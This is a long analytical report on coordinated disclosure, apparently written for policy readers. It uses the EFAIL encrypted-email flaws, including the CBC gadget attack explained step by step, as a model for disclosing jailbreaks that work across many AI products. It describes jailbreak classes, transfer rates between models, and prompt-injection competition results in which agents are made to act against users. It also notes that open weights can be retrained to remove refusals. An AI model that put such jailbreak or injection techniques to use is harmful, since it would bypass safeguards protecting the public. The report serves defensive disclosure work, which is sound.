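# EFAIL and the coordinated disclosure of jailbreaks that affect many AI products

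## What coordinated disclosure, EFAIL and jailbreaks are

In coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a security flaw first reports it privately to those who can fix it, then tells the public on an agreed date. The practice developed around ordinary software, and the simplest case involves one researcher and one company. EFAIL was a set of flaws in encrypted email that researchers made public in May 2018, after more than six months of private contact with dozens of companies.

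Jailbreaks are input techniques that get an AI model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. Some work on products from several companies. Whoever finds one of these is in roughly the same position as the researchers who found EFAIL, because there are many companies to tell and the details could do a lot of harm if they get out too soon.

### Between telling everyone and telling no one

A finder also has simpler options. One is full disclosure, which means publishing everything immediately, often with a working example of the attack, and giving the vendor a few hours' warning or none. The vendor is whoever ships the affected product, such as an email program or an AI service. Supporters argue that users deserve to know about flaws in the products they rely on, and that users who know can demand a fix or switch products. The opposite option is to keep the flaw secret permanently, sometimes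 under a non-disclosure agreement, a contract that forbids the finder to talk about it. Some vendors and researchers prefer this.

These descriptions follow *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* by the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which is hardly neutral. CERT/CC, part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has coordinated disclosures since its founding in 1988, and it regards both immediate publication and permanent secrecy as bad for the public. Immediate publication reveals the flaw to attackers while every user is still exposed. Permanent secrecy keeps users unaware of the flaw and offers less protection than it seems to because, as CERT/CC points out, attackers can discover the flaw on their own.

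The security technologist Bruce Schneier argued in *What "Efail" Tells Us About Email Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* that vendors fix flaws because they fear publication, and that without this threat they tend to ignore researchers and delay fixes. He recalled that this happened a lot in the 1990s. Coordinated disclosure is a bargain in which the vendor gets time to prepare a fix and the public then gets the facts. If the finder and the vendor cannot agree on a publication date, the finder may publish anyway.

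According to CERT/CC, the public announcement in a typical coordinated disclosure covers the existence of the flaw and what users should do about it, but leaves out the working attack.

An embargo is the period in which everyone told of a flaw agrees to keep it secret. A coordinator is a third party that passes a report to all affected vendors and manages the timing. CERT/CC is the best-known example. Many organisations still call the whole procedure "responsible disclosure". CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* explains that it avoids that name because vendors and finders disagree about what is responsible. Vendors call it irresponsible to publish before a patch exists, while finders call it irresponsible to leave a flaw unpatched.

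An embargo customarily lasts 90 days. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws, did much to spread the figure. Its deadline was stricter than a negotiated date because the team would publish whether or not the vendor was ready. Project Zero (2019) reported that vendors had fixed 1,629 flaws within 90 days and another 238 within a 14-day grace period, while 60 became public without a patch. The small number published without a patch is some evidence that the threat of publication worked.

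That custom is now breaking down. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that Project Zero will cut its disclosure window to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Three days later Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that its window will shrink to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting in January 2027. Anthropic's policy covers flaws it finds in other people's software, not jailbreaks of Claude. Both organisations give much the same reason, which is that AI models have become good at finding flaws, so a second finder, possibly a hostile one, is more likely to turn up while the first is still waiting to publish. An embargo as long as EFAIL's would be much harder to defend today.

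### Why many vendors are harder than one

When a flaw affects many vendors instead of one, the finder has to notify all of them, and each person notified is one more who might leak it. CERT/CC's *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy* assumes that each party has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking during a case, independently of the others. With *n* parties, the chance that nobody leaks is then 0.999 to the power *n*.

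| Parties told | Chance that nobody leaks |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 99% |
| 100 | about 90% |
| 1,000 | about 37% |

The one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption for illustration, and nobody has good measurements of the real one. The sizes in the table are realistic. CERT/CC notified 1,643 vendors about the flaws in Log4j, a widely used logging library, and believes it missed some. The table also leaves out the length of the embargo, and a longer embargo gives each party more chances to leak. CERT/CC considers a short embargo more reliable protection than a short list of recipients, because leaving a vendor off the list leaves its customers exposed.

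CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD* distinguishes two ways a flaw can affect many products. In the more common case, the products contain the same faulty component. Its maker writes one fix and everyone else has to build it in. This creates a patch dependency, meaning that one party's fix must wait for another party's or is useless without it. In the less common case, the products have the same flaw independently, often because they all follow a faulty specification, and each vendor must write its own fix. CERT/CC finds this case harder to coordinate, and still counts a 2002 example, involving a protocol for managing network equipment, among the most complex cases it has ever handled. Some vendors will be ready weeks before others, and the coordinator must then either hold back finished fixes or let the fast vendors' announcements expose the slow vendors' users.

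### EFAIL in brief

The servers that handle email normally hold it in readable form. People who need more privacy, such as journalists with sources to protect or companies with secrets, can encrypt their messages with one of two standards, OpenPGP or S/MIME, so that only the sender and recipient can read them. Eight researchers found that an attacker who had already obtained an encrypted message could make the recipient's email program decrypt it and send out the text. According to their EFAIL website, 25 of the 35 S/MIME programs and 10 of the 28 OpenPGP programs they tested were vulnerable. The first notices to vendors went out in October 2017, according to Schneier, and the findings were published on 14 May 2018, after a leak ended the embargo a day early.

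### Jailbreaks and the products they work on

AI developers train their models to refuse requests they consider dangerous, such as requests for help making a weapon. A jailbreak is a way to get past these refusals. A jailbreak class is a set of jailbreaks that exploit the same weakness, so blocking one wording does not block the rest. The class matters much more for disclosure than any single prompt, just as EFAIL's finders had to report a weakness in how email programs treat encrypted messages, not just one malicious email.

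The model's training is often only one of several obstacles to a jailbreak. Many developers add a safeguard classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look harmful. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), says a harmful request must then get past several AI systems instead of one. The developer can also make repairs in either the model or the classifier.

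People often use a model through a product from a company that did not train it. A base model is a trained model that other products are built on, either through a paid interface or from downloadable weights, the numbers that make up the model. A deployer is a company that builds a product on a base model made by someone else. People can reach Claude through Anthropic's website, through its paid interface, or inside other companies' products, such as the programming tool Cursor. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use this example in *FLARE-AI* to explain why a report that gives only the model's name may not contain enough information to act on. The developer also needs to know the version and how the finder reached it. Deployers may also have their own defences. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of large AI developers, notes that classifiers and user monitoring can be relevant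 to companies that configure their own deployments.

In CERT/CC's guidance, "deployer" has a wider meaning than in this report. It covers anyone who runs the software, including the customer who installs the patch.

### Two meanings of "universal"

Writers on jailbreaks use "universal" for two properties, and the confusion causes practical problems. CNAS calls a jailbreak universal if it works for many different forbidden requests, perhaps in unrelated fields. Barton-Cooper and Gleave use the word the same way in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026). But Longpre and colleagues use "universal flaws" to mean flaws that affect many AI systems at once.

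In this report, a "universal jailbreak" works for many different forbidden requests on a given model, and a "cross-model jailbreak" works on models from several developers. A jailbreak can be one without being the other. It might unlock nearly everything on one company's model and fail on all the others, or it might unlock a single narrow kind of request on every major model. Universality mainly affects how much harm a jailbreak could do. Cross-model reach makes a jailbreak resemble EFAIL, because it determines how many companies need to hear about it.

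An episode from June 2026 shows how much the first property can matter. After reports that outside researchers had jailbroken Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic withdrew the model from the public altogether. It has since restored access. According to CNAS, Anthropic maintained that the government had evidence only of a potential jailbreak that was "narrow" and "non-universal". Those terms described the range of requests the jailbreak covered. They didn't address whether the same technique worked on other companies' models, which a coordinator would want to know first.

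### How well the email procedure might fit

People who work on jailbreak disclosure disagree about how much of the software disclosure procedure can be applied to AI. Barton-Cooper, who has found and reported jailbreaks, and Gleave, who heads the AI testing organisation FAR.AI, want to adopt most of it. They propose an independent body that would handle jailbreaks the way CERT/CC handles software vulnerabilities. It would take in reports, notify every affected developer at once under a limited embargo, and help the finder publish afterwards.

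Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, argued that the existing disclosure procedure would need substantial changes to work for AI. People expect an AI model to make some mistakes, so one bad answer is little evidence of a flaw. Fixing a flaw may require retraining the model, and outsiders often cannot tell which version they are using or reproduce the flaw after the developer changes something.

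The point about mistakes is weaker for jailbreaks than for the biased or unreliable behaviour that also concerned Cattell and colleagues. They write that a report of one email missed by a spam filter is of little use, but a report of an easily repeated way around the filter is valuable. A report of a jailbreak is of the second kind. Their points about repairs and versions are harder to answer.

CERT/CC once published a notice about a weakness in all classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard training method, and found no obvious vendor to contact. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), in its current web edition, concludes that the traditional model, in which the vendor is the party best placed to fix the problem, may not suit some flaws in AI. Jailbreaks are probably an easier case, at least when reporting to the developers of the leading models,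 who are few and easy to name. The deployers who use those models are numerous and hard to identify.

Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, adopted a *Responsible Disclosure Policy* in August 2026 that classes universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities. For these, developers generally get no more than 60 days before publication, and Transluce may also alert other developers if it believes that a flaw transfers to their systems. But the policy's definition of a security vulnerability requires a specific and feasible technical fix, and people often disagree about whether a given class of jailbreak has one. Transluce handles most other misbehaviour by models case by case, partly because some of it is an unsolved scientific problem and a deadline cannot produce a solution.

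EFAIL and jailbreaks also put different people at risk. EFAIL endangered users of the affected email programs, and a warning let them protect themselves by no longer decrypting messages in those programs. With a jailbreak, the attacker is the product's user and the victims may never have used the product, so telling the public has to be justified by something other than self-protection.

The question at each step of disclosure is therefore which parts of the email procedure carry over to a jailbreak class and which assume things that AI products lack. The finder has to locate the flaw and whoever can fix it, rate its severity, choose a channel and perhaps a coordinator, notify the vendors and set a deadline, get the flaw fixed and the fix checked, and then warn the public and publish the details.

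## What EFAIL broke and who could fix it

A finder needs to know which layer of a system a flaw is in, because different people maintain each layer and can usually fix only their own. Encrypted email has three relevant layers. The standards, S/MIME and OpenPGP, define how messages are encrypted and formatted. Shared libraries encrypt and decrypt messages for many programs. The main one for OpenPGP is GnuPG, a free tool that other software calls to decrypt messages. Email programs such as Apple Mail and Mozilla's Thunderbird display the decrypted text, often using a plug-in to connect to the library.

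EFAIL consisted of two flaws that people often confused with each other because both made email programs leak decrypted text. To exploit either one, an attacker sends the victim an altered copy of an encrypted message. The victim's email program decrypts the message and leaks the text through ordinary features of HTML, the language of web pages, which many emails also use. For example, an HTML email can include an image that the program has to fetch from a web address. If that address contains the decrypted text, whoever runs the server receives it.

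### The gadget attack

S/MIME programs encrypt a message in blocks of fixed size, 16 bytes each with the common cipher AES. They used a method called cipher block chaining (CBC), in which decrypting a block takes two steps. The program puts the encrypted block through the cipher with the secret key, then combines the result with the encrypted block before it:

`P_i = dec(C_i) XOR C_(i-1)`

Here `P_i` is the readable text of block *i*, `C_i` is the encrypted block, and `dec` is decryption with the key. XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match.

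The second step is the weak one, because the attacker can change the preceding encrypted block, and each bit flipped there flips the same bit of the readable text. Suppose that blocks are one byte long, `dec` gives 6A in hexadecimal, and the preceding encrypted byte is 2B. Then 6A XOR 2B = 41, which is the code for "A". If the attacker changes 2B to 28, the result is 6A XOR 28 = 42, which is "B". The attacker can work out this change without the key or the 6A by knowing that the original letter was "A", because 41 XOR 42 = 03 and 2B XOR 03 = 28.

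An attacker can easily know some of an email's original text. According to the EFAIL website, S/MIME messages usually begin with the same standard header, which gives the attacker at least one full block of known text. The researchers called a pair of encrypted blocks with known text a gadget, because an attacker can reuse it to write block after block of chosen text into the message, including an HTML image. Each altered block also decrypts to random characters, which the attacker has to get the email program to ignore. The researchers managed this, and in their tests a single malicious email could extract the text of up to 500 S/MIME messages.

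Cryptographers had known about this weakness of CBC for many years. The usual remedy is an integrity check, a value stored with the message that no longer matches if anyone alters the message. S/MIME had no such check for encrypted text. A digital signature did not help, since the attacker could remove it. The flaw was therefore in the S/MIME standard, and a program that followed the standard correctly could still be vulnerable.

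OpenPGP used a related method, cipher feedback, with much the same weakness. But it also had an integrity check, the Modification Detection Code (MDC), which GnuPG had supported since 2000. A program that discarded every message with a missing or incorrect MDC was safe from the gadget attack. Some programs showed a warning but still displayed the message, which sent its text to the attacker. Others accepted an older OpenPGP message format that had no MDC, and an attacker could convert a newer message into that format.

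OpenPGP programs also compress text before encrypting it, which makes it harder for an attacker to guess the contents of the first block. The EFAIL website gives a success rate against OpenPGP of about one in three attempts. The researchers regarded compression as a technical nuisance that later work would probably reduce, rather than a defence.

### Direct exfiltration

Direct exfiltration worked without altering the encrypted message. The attacker built an email in several parts, placing the stolen message between two parts that contained the attacker's own HTML. A vulnerable email program decrypted the message and joined all the parts into a single HTML page. This made the private text part of an image's web address, and the program sent the text to the attacker's server when it tried to load the image.

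Better encryption would not have prevented this, because the mail program decrypted the message correctly before leaking it. A draft of *Efail*, by Poddebniak, Dresen and colleagues, identified five programs vulnerable to the attack: Apple Mail, Apple's iOS Mail, Thunderbird, Postbox and MailMate. The two Apple programs loaded images without asking, so the victim only had to open the message. The attack on the other three needed some action from the user, such as a click. Thunderbird had had the flaw since version 0.1, in 2003.

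The fault was in the email programs, which should have kept decrypted text apart from untrusted HTML. Their developers could usually fix it without waiting for a new standard. But some companies decrypt incoming mail at a gateway before it reaches the employee's email program, which then can't distinguish the part that was encrypted. Poddebniak and colleagues found that 17 of the 48 programs they tested would leak text if a gateway replaced the encrypted part with the decrypted one. Companies that use such gateways also need a fix from the gateway's maker.

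Several of the same researchers later put more of the blame on the standards. Schwenk, Brinkmann and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Mitigation of Attacks on Email End-to-End Encryption* that MIME, the standard for emails with several parts, lets an encrypted part appear anywhere in the message. Many programs therefore decrypted it wherever they found it, even if the surroundings had changed since the sender wrote it. Senders could not prevent the leak, because it happened in the recipient's program. The researchers proposed tying the encrypted text to its original surroundings, so that decryption fails if an attacker moves it. This doesn't excuse the five programs, but it suggests that repairing them one by one would not have solved the problem permanently.

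### How many programs were vulnerable

Poddebniak, Dresen and colleagues (2018) examined 48 email programs. Thirteen had no encryption or had encryption modules that the researchers could not get to work, which left 35. The final version of their paper, *Efail*, reports ways to extract text from 23 of 35 S/MIME programs and 10 of 28 OpenPGP programs.

The EFAIL website lists 25 of 35 programs as leaking text through S/MIME. The final paper's figure of 23 is better because it matches the program-by-program results in the draft, where 18 programs leaked text without any user action and five leaked it only with some. The website does not explain its number, but the error has two plausible sources. The draft's text splits the 23 into 17 and eight, which add up to 25, and 25 is also the number of tested programs that supported S/MIME.

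Ten of the 35 programs tested did not support S/MIME, so the attacks worked on 23 of the 25 that did. Only Claws and Mutt resisted. For OpenPGP, the researchers counted 28 programs that supported the standard, and about a third of them failed. This is roughly what one would expect if S/MIME's flaw was in the standard and OpenPGP's was in how particular programs used an existing check.

| | Supported the standard | Vulnerable | Share |
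|---|---|---|---|
| S/MIME | 25 | 23 | 92% |
| OpenPGP | 28 | 10 | 36% |

The tests were less good at showing which piece of software had failed. An OpenPGP result for Thunderbird, for example, depends on Thunderbird, its plug-in Enigmail and GnuPG. Werner Koch, GnuPG's main developer, complained about this on the day of publication. In *Mailpile on Efail*, Koch (2018) called the missing version numbers for plug-ins and encryption tools "a major flaw in the paper". He also noted that the results showed GnuPG's Outlook plug-in as vulnerable only with Outlook 2007, which the plug-in's makers no longer supported.

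Koch had a point, because the same plug-in passed with three newer versions of Outlook, and a developer could not tell from the test alone whether to look in the plug-in or in Outlook. The slides from the researchers' conference talk that August, Poddebniak, Dresen and colleagues' *EFAIL* (2018), did list the plug-ins, with versions for the vulnerable ones. Anyone preparing a report to several vendors would do well to include such details from the start.

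### Which layer, and who had to wait

EFAIL had elements of both problems that CERT/CC distinguishes, a faulty shared component and a faulty specification, plus some mistakes in individual programs.

| Flaw | Layer | Who could fix it | Who had to wait for whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gadget attack on S/MIME: no integrity check | Standard | The S/MIME working group, then every program's developers | Programs waited for the new standard, and senders for recipients whose programs supported it |
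| Gadget attack on OpenPGP: vague rule on failed checks | Standard | The OpenPGP working group | Nobody had to wait, since a program could already refuse altered messages |
| Gadget attack on OpenPGP: text released despite a failed or missing check | Shared library | GnuPG's developers | GnuPG could act alone, but makers of software built on it needed warning |
| Gadget attack on OpenPGP: failure signal ignored | Program or plug-in | Developers of Enigmail, GPG Suite and similar software | Nobody, if GnuPG reported an error; with older ciphers, plug-ins depended on GnuPG for a clear one |
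| Direct exfiltration | Program, and sometimes a gateway | Apple, Mozilla and other program makers | Plug-in makers depended partly on the program around them |

The standards took the longest to fix. In November 2017 Koch told the researchers that a new OpenPGP encryption method would probably take at least three years to spread, judging by how long the MDC had taken. For S/MIME, a new method also leaves old messages unprotected. An attacker may have copied them years ago, and the recipient's program must either keep decrypting them unsafely or stop and lock users out of their own archives.

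In the meantime, a program's developers could block every way an email might contact an outside server. Poddebniak and colleagues agreed that this would stop all their attacks, but they considered it a short-term measure, partly because an attacker could tamper with an attachment so that it leaked the text later, outside the email program. Blocking every route was also hard. They found that 40 of 47 programs had at least one that needed no action from the user. Remote images were the obvious route, but some programs also contacted servers to check a message's certificates.

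A user could not solve the problem by choosing a secure email program. A sender encrypts each email so that every recipient, and normally the sender too, can read it. An attacker could target any of these people, so one person's vulnerable program was enough to expose the whole exchange.

Plug-ins added to the confusion about who was responsible for what. Apple's first repair for direct exfiltration covered only S/MIME, because a separate product, GPG Suite, handled OpenPGP in Apple Mail. GPG Suite's developers then applied their own repair to both standards. Schwenk and colleagues observed that this more or less patched Apple's S/MIME code for Apple.

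Enigmail's developer, Patrick Brunschwig, could fix less. When Schinzel opened a private report in Enigmail's bug tracker (*Efail*, 2017), Brunschwig replied that he could not change Thunderbird's default handling of HTML. For the problems he could address, he could only warn the user. Months later, he fixed the part in Enigmail's own code, which from February 2018 discarded the text whenever GnuPG reported that decryption had failed.

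### The dispute over GnuPG

The most heated argument about EFAIL was over whether GnuPG should have done this for everyone. Koch (2018) gave his side in *Efail or OpenPGP is safer than S/MIME*, published on the day the findings came out. By his account, the researchers sent GnuPG an advisory on 24 November 2017, and he answered within hours that the attack should not work on messages with an MDC. They replied that they could convert such a message to the form without one. They also noted that GnuPG then returned an error but Enigmail displayed the message anyway.

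Koch concluded that the mistake was Enigmail's. Since 2015, GnuPG had reported failure when a message used a modern cipher and had no MDC. Programs that called GnuPG through its interface library, GPGME, would detect the failure and, he believed, handle it properly. The researchers asked for a phone call, but it did not take place. Koch heard nothing more, closed the issue in December and forgot about it.

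In *Was the Efail disclosure horribly screwed up?*, a post on his blog Cryptography Engineering, the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote that GnuPG was "very much at fault". GnuPG handed over decrypted text before checking that it was genuine, and reported the error afterwards. Cryptographers advise against this because the calling program already has the text and may use it. Green accepted that the design might have been reasonable originally, but developers kept misusing it, and he thought GnuPG's team should have protected users from such a common mistake.

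GnuPG released decrypted text before it finished checking the MDC because OpenPGP tools can decrypt a large message as a stream, passing on each piece when it is ready, and the MDC comes at the end. To withhold the text until the check is complete, a tool must first store the whole message. That could be awkward for a huge backup file, but Poddebniak and colleagues thought that modern computers could easily do it for email.

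They also suggested a third culprit, the OpenPGP standard. It required software to treat a failed check as "a security problem" and recommended reporting it to the user, but did not make clear whether the software should still release the text. On this reading, GnuPG followed the standard by reporting an error, and Enigmail did not violate it either.

Outsiders disagreed about whether the standards or the email programs were at fault. Dark Reading's *'EFAIL' Email Encryption Flaw Research Stirs Debate* (2018) reported that several security experts blamed certain email programs and not the two standards. Schneier took both positions in one essay, first describing EFAIL as a vulnerability in a standard and later writing that nothing was wrong with PGP or S/MIME in themselves. The researchers seem to have softened their position a little. They described changing the standards as "necessary"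 in the abstract of their draft, but only "advisable" in the final version.

Koch's defence is fairly strong for messages encrypted with most modern ciphers, where GnuPG did report a failure and Enigmail's code ignored it. It is much weaker for older ciphers and for one newer cipher, Twofish. If the MDC was missing from those messages, GnuPG printed a warning but did not report that decryption had failed. Brunschwig ended up writing code to search GnuPG's output for the English words of the warning. Developers should not have to do that to find out whether a message is safe to display. In his bug report for the change, *Efail*, Brunschwig admitted to an "aversion for such hacks" and was not sure that the method worked on every platform.

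GnuPG's developers closed this gap in version 2.2.8, released in June 2018, which treated a missing MDC as a hard failure with every cipher. By then, others had already written their own protection. GPGTools' *GPG Suite 2018.2*, which still came with GnuPG 2.2.7, changed the library between GnuPG and Apple Mail so that it returned no text if the MDC was missing or corrupted, according to its release notes.

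In fairness to Koch, stricter checking caused problems for people who had done nothing wrong. After an Enigmail update, one user complained in Brunschwig's bug report that he could no longer read his email, because some of the people writing to him used software that added no MDC and he could not make them change it. GnuPG's developers also worried about other people's software. In the mailing-list discussion of the 2.2.8 change, *Feature suggestion*, one participant wanted the makers of tools that used GnuPG to hear about it early enough to prepare. So GnuPG could not have changed its behaviour immediately in November 2017, but it had almost six months before publication, and the eventual change came within weeks of publication.

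The whole argument was about the smaller part of EFAIL. Even a perfect GnuPG would not have protected the 23 S/MIME programs or prevented direct exfiltration. GnuPG's official response, *Efail press release* (Hansen, 2018), explicitly covered only OpenPGP. Green thought the damage to S/MIME was the big story and that the press had largely missed it.

### A fix without an owner

The OpenPGP gadget attack was probably easiest to fix in GnuPG. One change by its developers would have reached the users of Enigmail, GPG Suite and any other software that called GnuPG, including programs the researchers had never tested. Instead, the developers of each plug-in had to learn about the problem and write their own check. Developers who didn't hear about it, or who got the check wrong, left their users exposed.

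Each group had a decent argument that the bug belonged to someone else. GnuPG's team could point to plug-ins that ignored errors. Plug-in developers could point to GnuPG's unclear signals or to the email program around them, and everyone could point to the standards. Boing Boing's *mime considered harmful* (2018) described the same finger-pointing in the days after publication and remarked that "No one is responsible for email itself". When the maintainers of every layer can reasonably blame another, there may be no one responsible for making the most efficient fix.

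Schneier called GnuPG's defence "arguably true, but irrelevant" and thought the team should fix the problem anyway. Whoever runs a disclosure should likewise separate the question of who is at fault from the question of who could protect the most users with one change, and should put the second question directly to the maintainers of the shared layer. The maintainers are more likely to agree if they can see how many products make the same mistake.

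The EFAIL researchers made this harder by removing details of other products from the copies of the paper they sent to individual vendors. Redaction limits the damage from a leak, but it also hides the pattern across products from each vendor. In late April 2018 Koch received one of these redacted copies through a developer of KMail, another email program. His team discussed it and again saw nothing for GnuPG to do. According to Koch, they also could not tell which other developers needed their help because of the redactions.

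## Why one jailbreak can work on many AI products, and who can fix it

AI products have layers too. The bottom layer is a base model, often with a safeguard classifier around it. The top layer is the deployer's product, which adds its own instructions and tools and perhaps its own filters. Users normally see only the product. If one jailbreak works on ten products, the finder can't tell from that alone whether ten companies have a problem to fix or only one.

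There are four common ways for products to end up with the same weakness, and the finder needs to contact different people in each.

| Why the products share the weakness | Who can fix it | Who has to wait | Who may not know | Closest part of EFAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They use one hosted model | The model's developer, for everyone | Deployers, though they have nothing to install | Deployers and their customers | GnuPG, the shared library |
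| They run copies of the same downloaded weights | Each deployer, for its own copy | Deployers who need corrected weights from the developer | Deployers whom the developer cannot identify | The copy of GnuPG that came with GPG Suite |
| Their models come from different developers but had similar training | Each developer, for its own model | Only each developer's own deployers | Developers whose models the finder did not test | Direct exfiltration, more than the S/MIME standard |
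| They use the same bought-in safeguard | The safeguard's maker | Deployers who use it | Deployers who think of their product as unrelated to the others | The company mail gateway |

### One hosted model behind many products

This is probably the most common arrangement among well-known products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 prominent AI agents, products that carry out tasks with little supervision. Nearly all relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Only the leading AI companies and Chinese developers ran their own models. The index covers large or popular products as they stood at the end of 2025, so smaller ones may differ.

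Staufer and colleagues warn that this dependence creates "single points of failure". But it also makes disclosure easier, because a report to one AI developer can be enough to protect every product that uses its model, whereas EFAIL's finders had to write to dozens of companies. The model runs on computers that the developer controls, so deployers don't have to install anything. If GnuPG's developers had changed their software in November 2017, the new version would still have had to reach each user's computer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that AI companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn about it.

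A single fix may not protect every product, though, so the developer has to check every version of the model and every service that offers it. Developers often offer several versions at once, because deployers like to stay on one they have already tested. Repairing the newest version doesn't protect products that use an older one. Some developers also sell their models through other companies' cloud services, and a classifier that runs on the developer's own service may not cover those customers.

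The deployer may well receive the report because its name is on the product, but it can't change the model. HubSpot's Breeze, one of the products that Staufer and colleagues studied in detail, lets businesses build agents for their own work. It supports only OpenAI's models and selects one automatically. A jailbreak in one of these agents could involve OpenAI, HubSpot and the customer. None of them sees the whole system, since HubSpot can't foresee everything its customers will build and the customers can't inspect the model.

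While it waits, a deployer can add a filter, restrict what the product can do, or switch to another model. Nine of the 30 agents let customers choose between models from different companies. Switching is a good temporary defence against a jailbreak that works on one developer's models, but a poor one against a cross-model jailbreak. Patrick Brunschwig was in a similar position in 2017, when he could change his plug-in, Enigmail, but not Thunderbird. Many deployers may have less to start with than he did, since the researchers found no documented guardrails for nine of the agents.

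### Copies that nobody can recall

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and a downloaded copy works without any connection to the developer. If someone later finds a jailbreak, the developer can publish corrected weights and take down the old ones, but this does not affect the copies people already have. Many of those people will have modified their copies, and some will have published the modified versions under new names.

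Old versions of ordinary software also stay in use, and EFAIL had a mild form of this problem. GPG Suite came with its own copy of GnuPG, so its users generally had to wait for GPG Suite's developers to include a newer one. Those users wanted the fix, whereas the person running an old copy of an AI model may be an attacker with good reason to keep it. That attacker may not need the jailbreak, because anyone with the model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing requests.

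So a fix for downloaded weights can't take a dangerous ability away from people who already have the model, but it can protect the products of deployers who let strangers use their copies. The deployer of a homework helper or a customer-service assistant does not want it to explain how to build a weapon, even if a determined person could get the same answer from a private copy.

Each deployer has to make that repair itself. It can put a classifier around its copy immediately, or wait for corrected weights, install them, and repeat any training it had done on the originals. The developer often can't warn these deployers privately because it doesn't know who they are. A deployer may have downloaded the weights without becoming a customer, or got its copy from someone else.

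### How far jailbreaks transfer between developers

A jailbreak transfers if it was made for one model and also works on another. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) cites attacks from 2023 that were developed on two open-weight models, Vicuna and Guanaco, and succeeded more than 45% of the time on GPT-4 and Claude-1 and more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5. Those models are now several generations old.

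More recent results vary much more between models. *JailBound* (2026) tested attacks developed on a Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, against other models. Average success rates on four of Meta's Llama models ranged from 24% to 50%. Hosted models from Anthropic and OpenAI had the lowest rates of any tested, with Google's Gemini models in between. The hosted models may have had better training, or classifiers around them may have blocked the attacks. The experiment could not separate these explanations. The difference matters for disclosure because a deployer that runs its own copy of a model gets the training but not the developer's classifier.

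The most detailed recent evidence on leading models concerns a related flaw, prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or document make an AI agent act against its user. For *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition with 464 participants and 13 models from nine developers. They then retried 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others.

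| Model under attack | Share of the attacks that worked |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 53% |
| Nova 1 Premier | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% |

Attacks transferred much better in some directions than in others. Claude Opus 4.5 was the hardest model to beat, and the 44 attacks that beat it worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that beat Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which reported on an earlier competition, also found that attacks on some models transferred much better than attacks on others, and warned of correlated failures. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research with its own tests, found that some jailbreaks succeeded more often on a second model than on the one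 they were made for. It suggests this happens when the second model has weaker safeguards.

These figures probably overstate transfer somewhat, because participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on others. The sample of 44 attacks is also small, and developers may defend against prompt injection and jailbreaks differently. But the general pattern is plausible for both. As a rough rule, a finder who has broken one of the best-defended models should assume that weaker ones are affected until tests show otherwise, while breaking a weak model is little evidence about the strong ones.

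Other tests show that many companies' safeguards can fail, but not that one jailbreak defeats them all. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* that its staff had used common techniques to get past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. It did not try one jailbreak on all four. Constantin (2026) reports in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that the networking company Cisco recorded success rates of up to 88% and found no chatbot that resisted completely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, but only in two of four leading models. Cross-model jailbreaks do exist, and CERT/CC has published a notice about two of them, but a finder should not assume that every serious jailbreak works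 across models.

### Is similar training like a shared standard?

Models from different companies could fail alike because their developers trained them in similar ways. There is decent indirect evidence for this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on one set of test results, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were more strongly correlated among more accurate models, even when the models had different developers and designs. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that the number of providers may overstate how independent a group of models is.

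*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It suggests three possible reasons: developers use much of the same public internet text, train models on human feedback in similar ways, and build them on the same basic architecture. The correlations are limited evidence that models share weaknesses to jailbreaks, because they measure forecasting errors and because a surprising event makes every reasonable forecaster wrong in the same direction.

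In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested 10,329 jailbreak prompts, made from 33 known techniques and 313 harmful requests, on 20 open-weight models from three families. They also measured how similarly each pair of models represented harmless text internally. When two models were very similar, a jailbreak's strength on one was always a good guide to whether it would work on the other. Some dissimilar models also shared jailbreaks. Training one model to imitate another's harmless answers made the two more similar and made jailbreaks transfer between them more often. This suggests that a model trained on a competing model's output may share some of that model's weaknesses.

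A jailbreak that works on many AI products is partly comparable to the flaw in S/MIME, where nearly every program was vulnerable because nearly every developer had followed the same flawed standard. In both cases, no single company caused the problem, and a finder who reports it to only one company leaves the others exposed.

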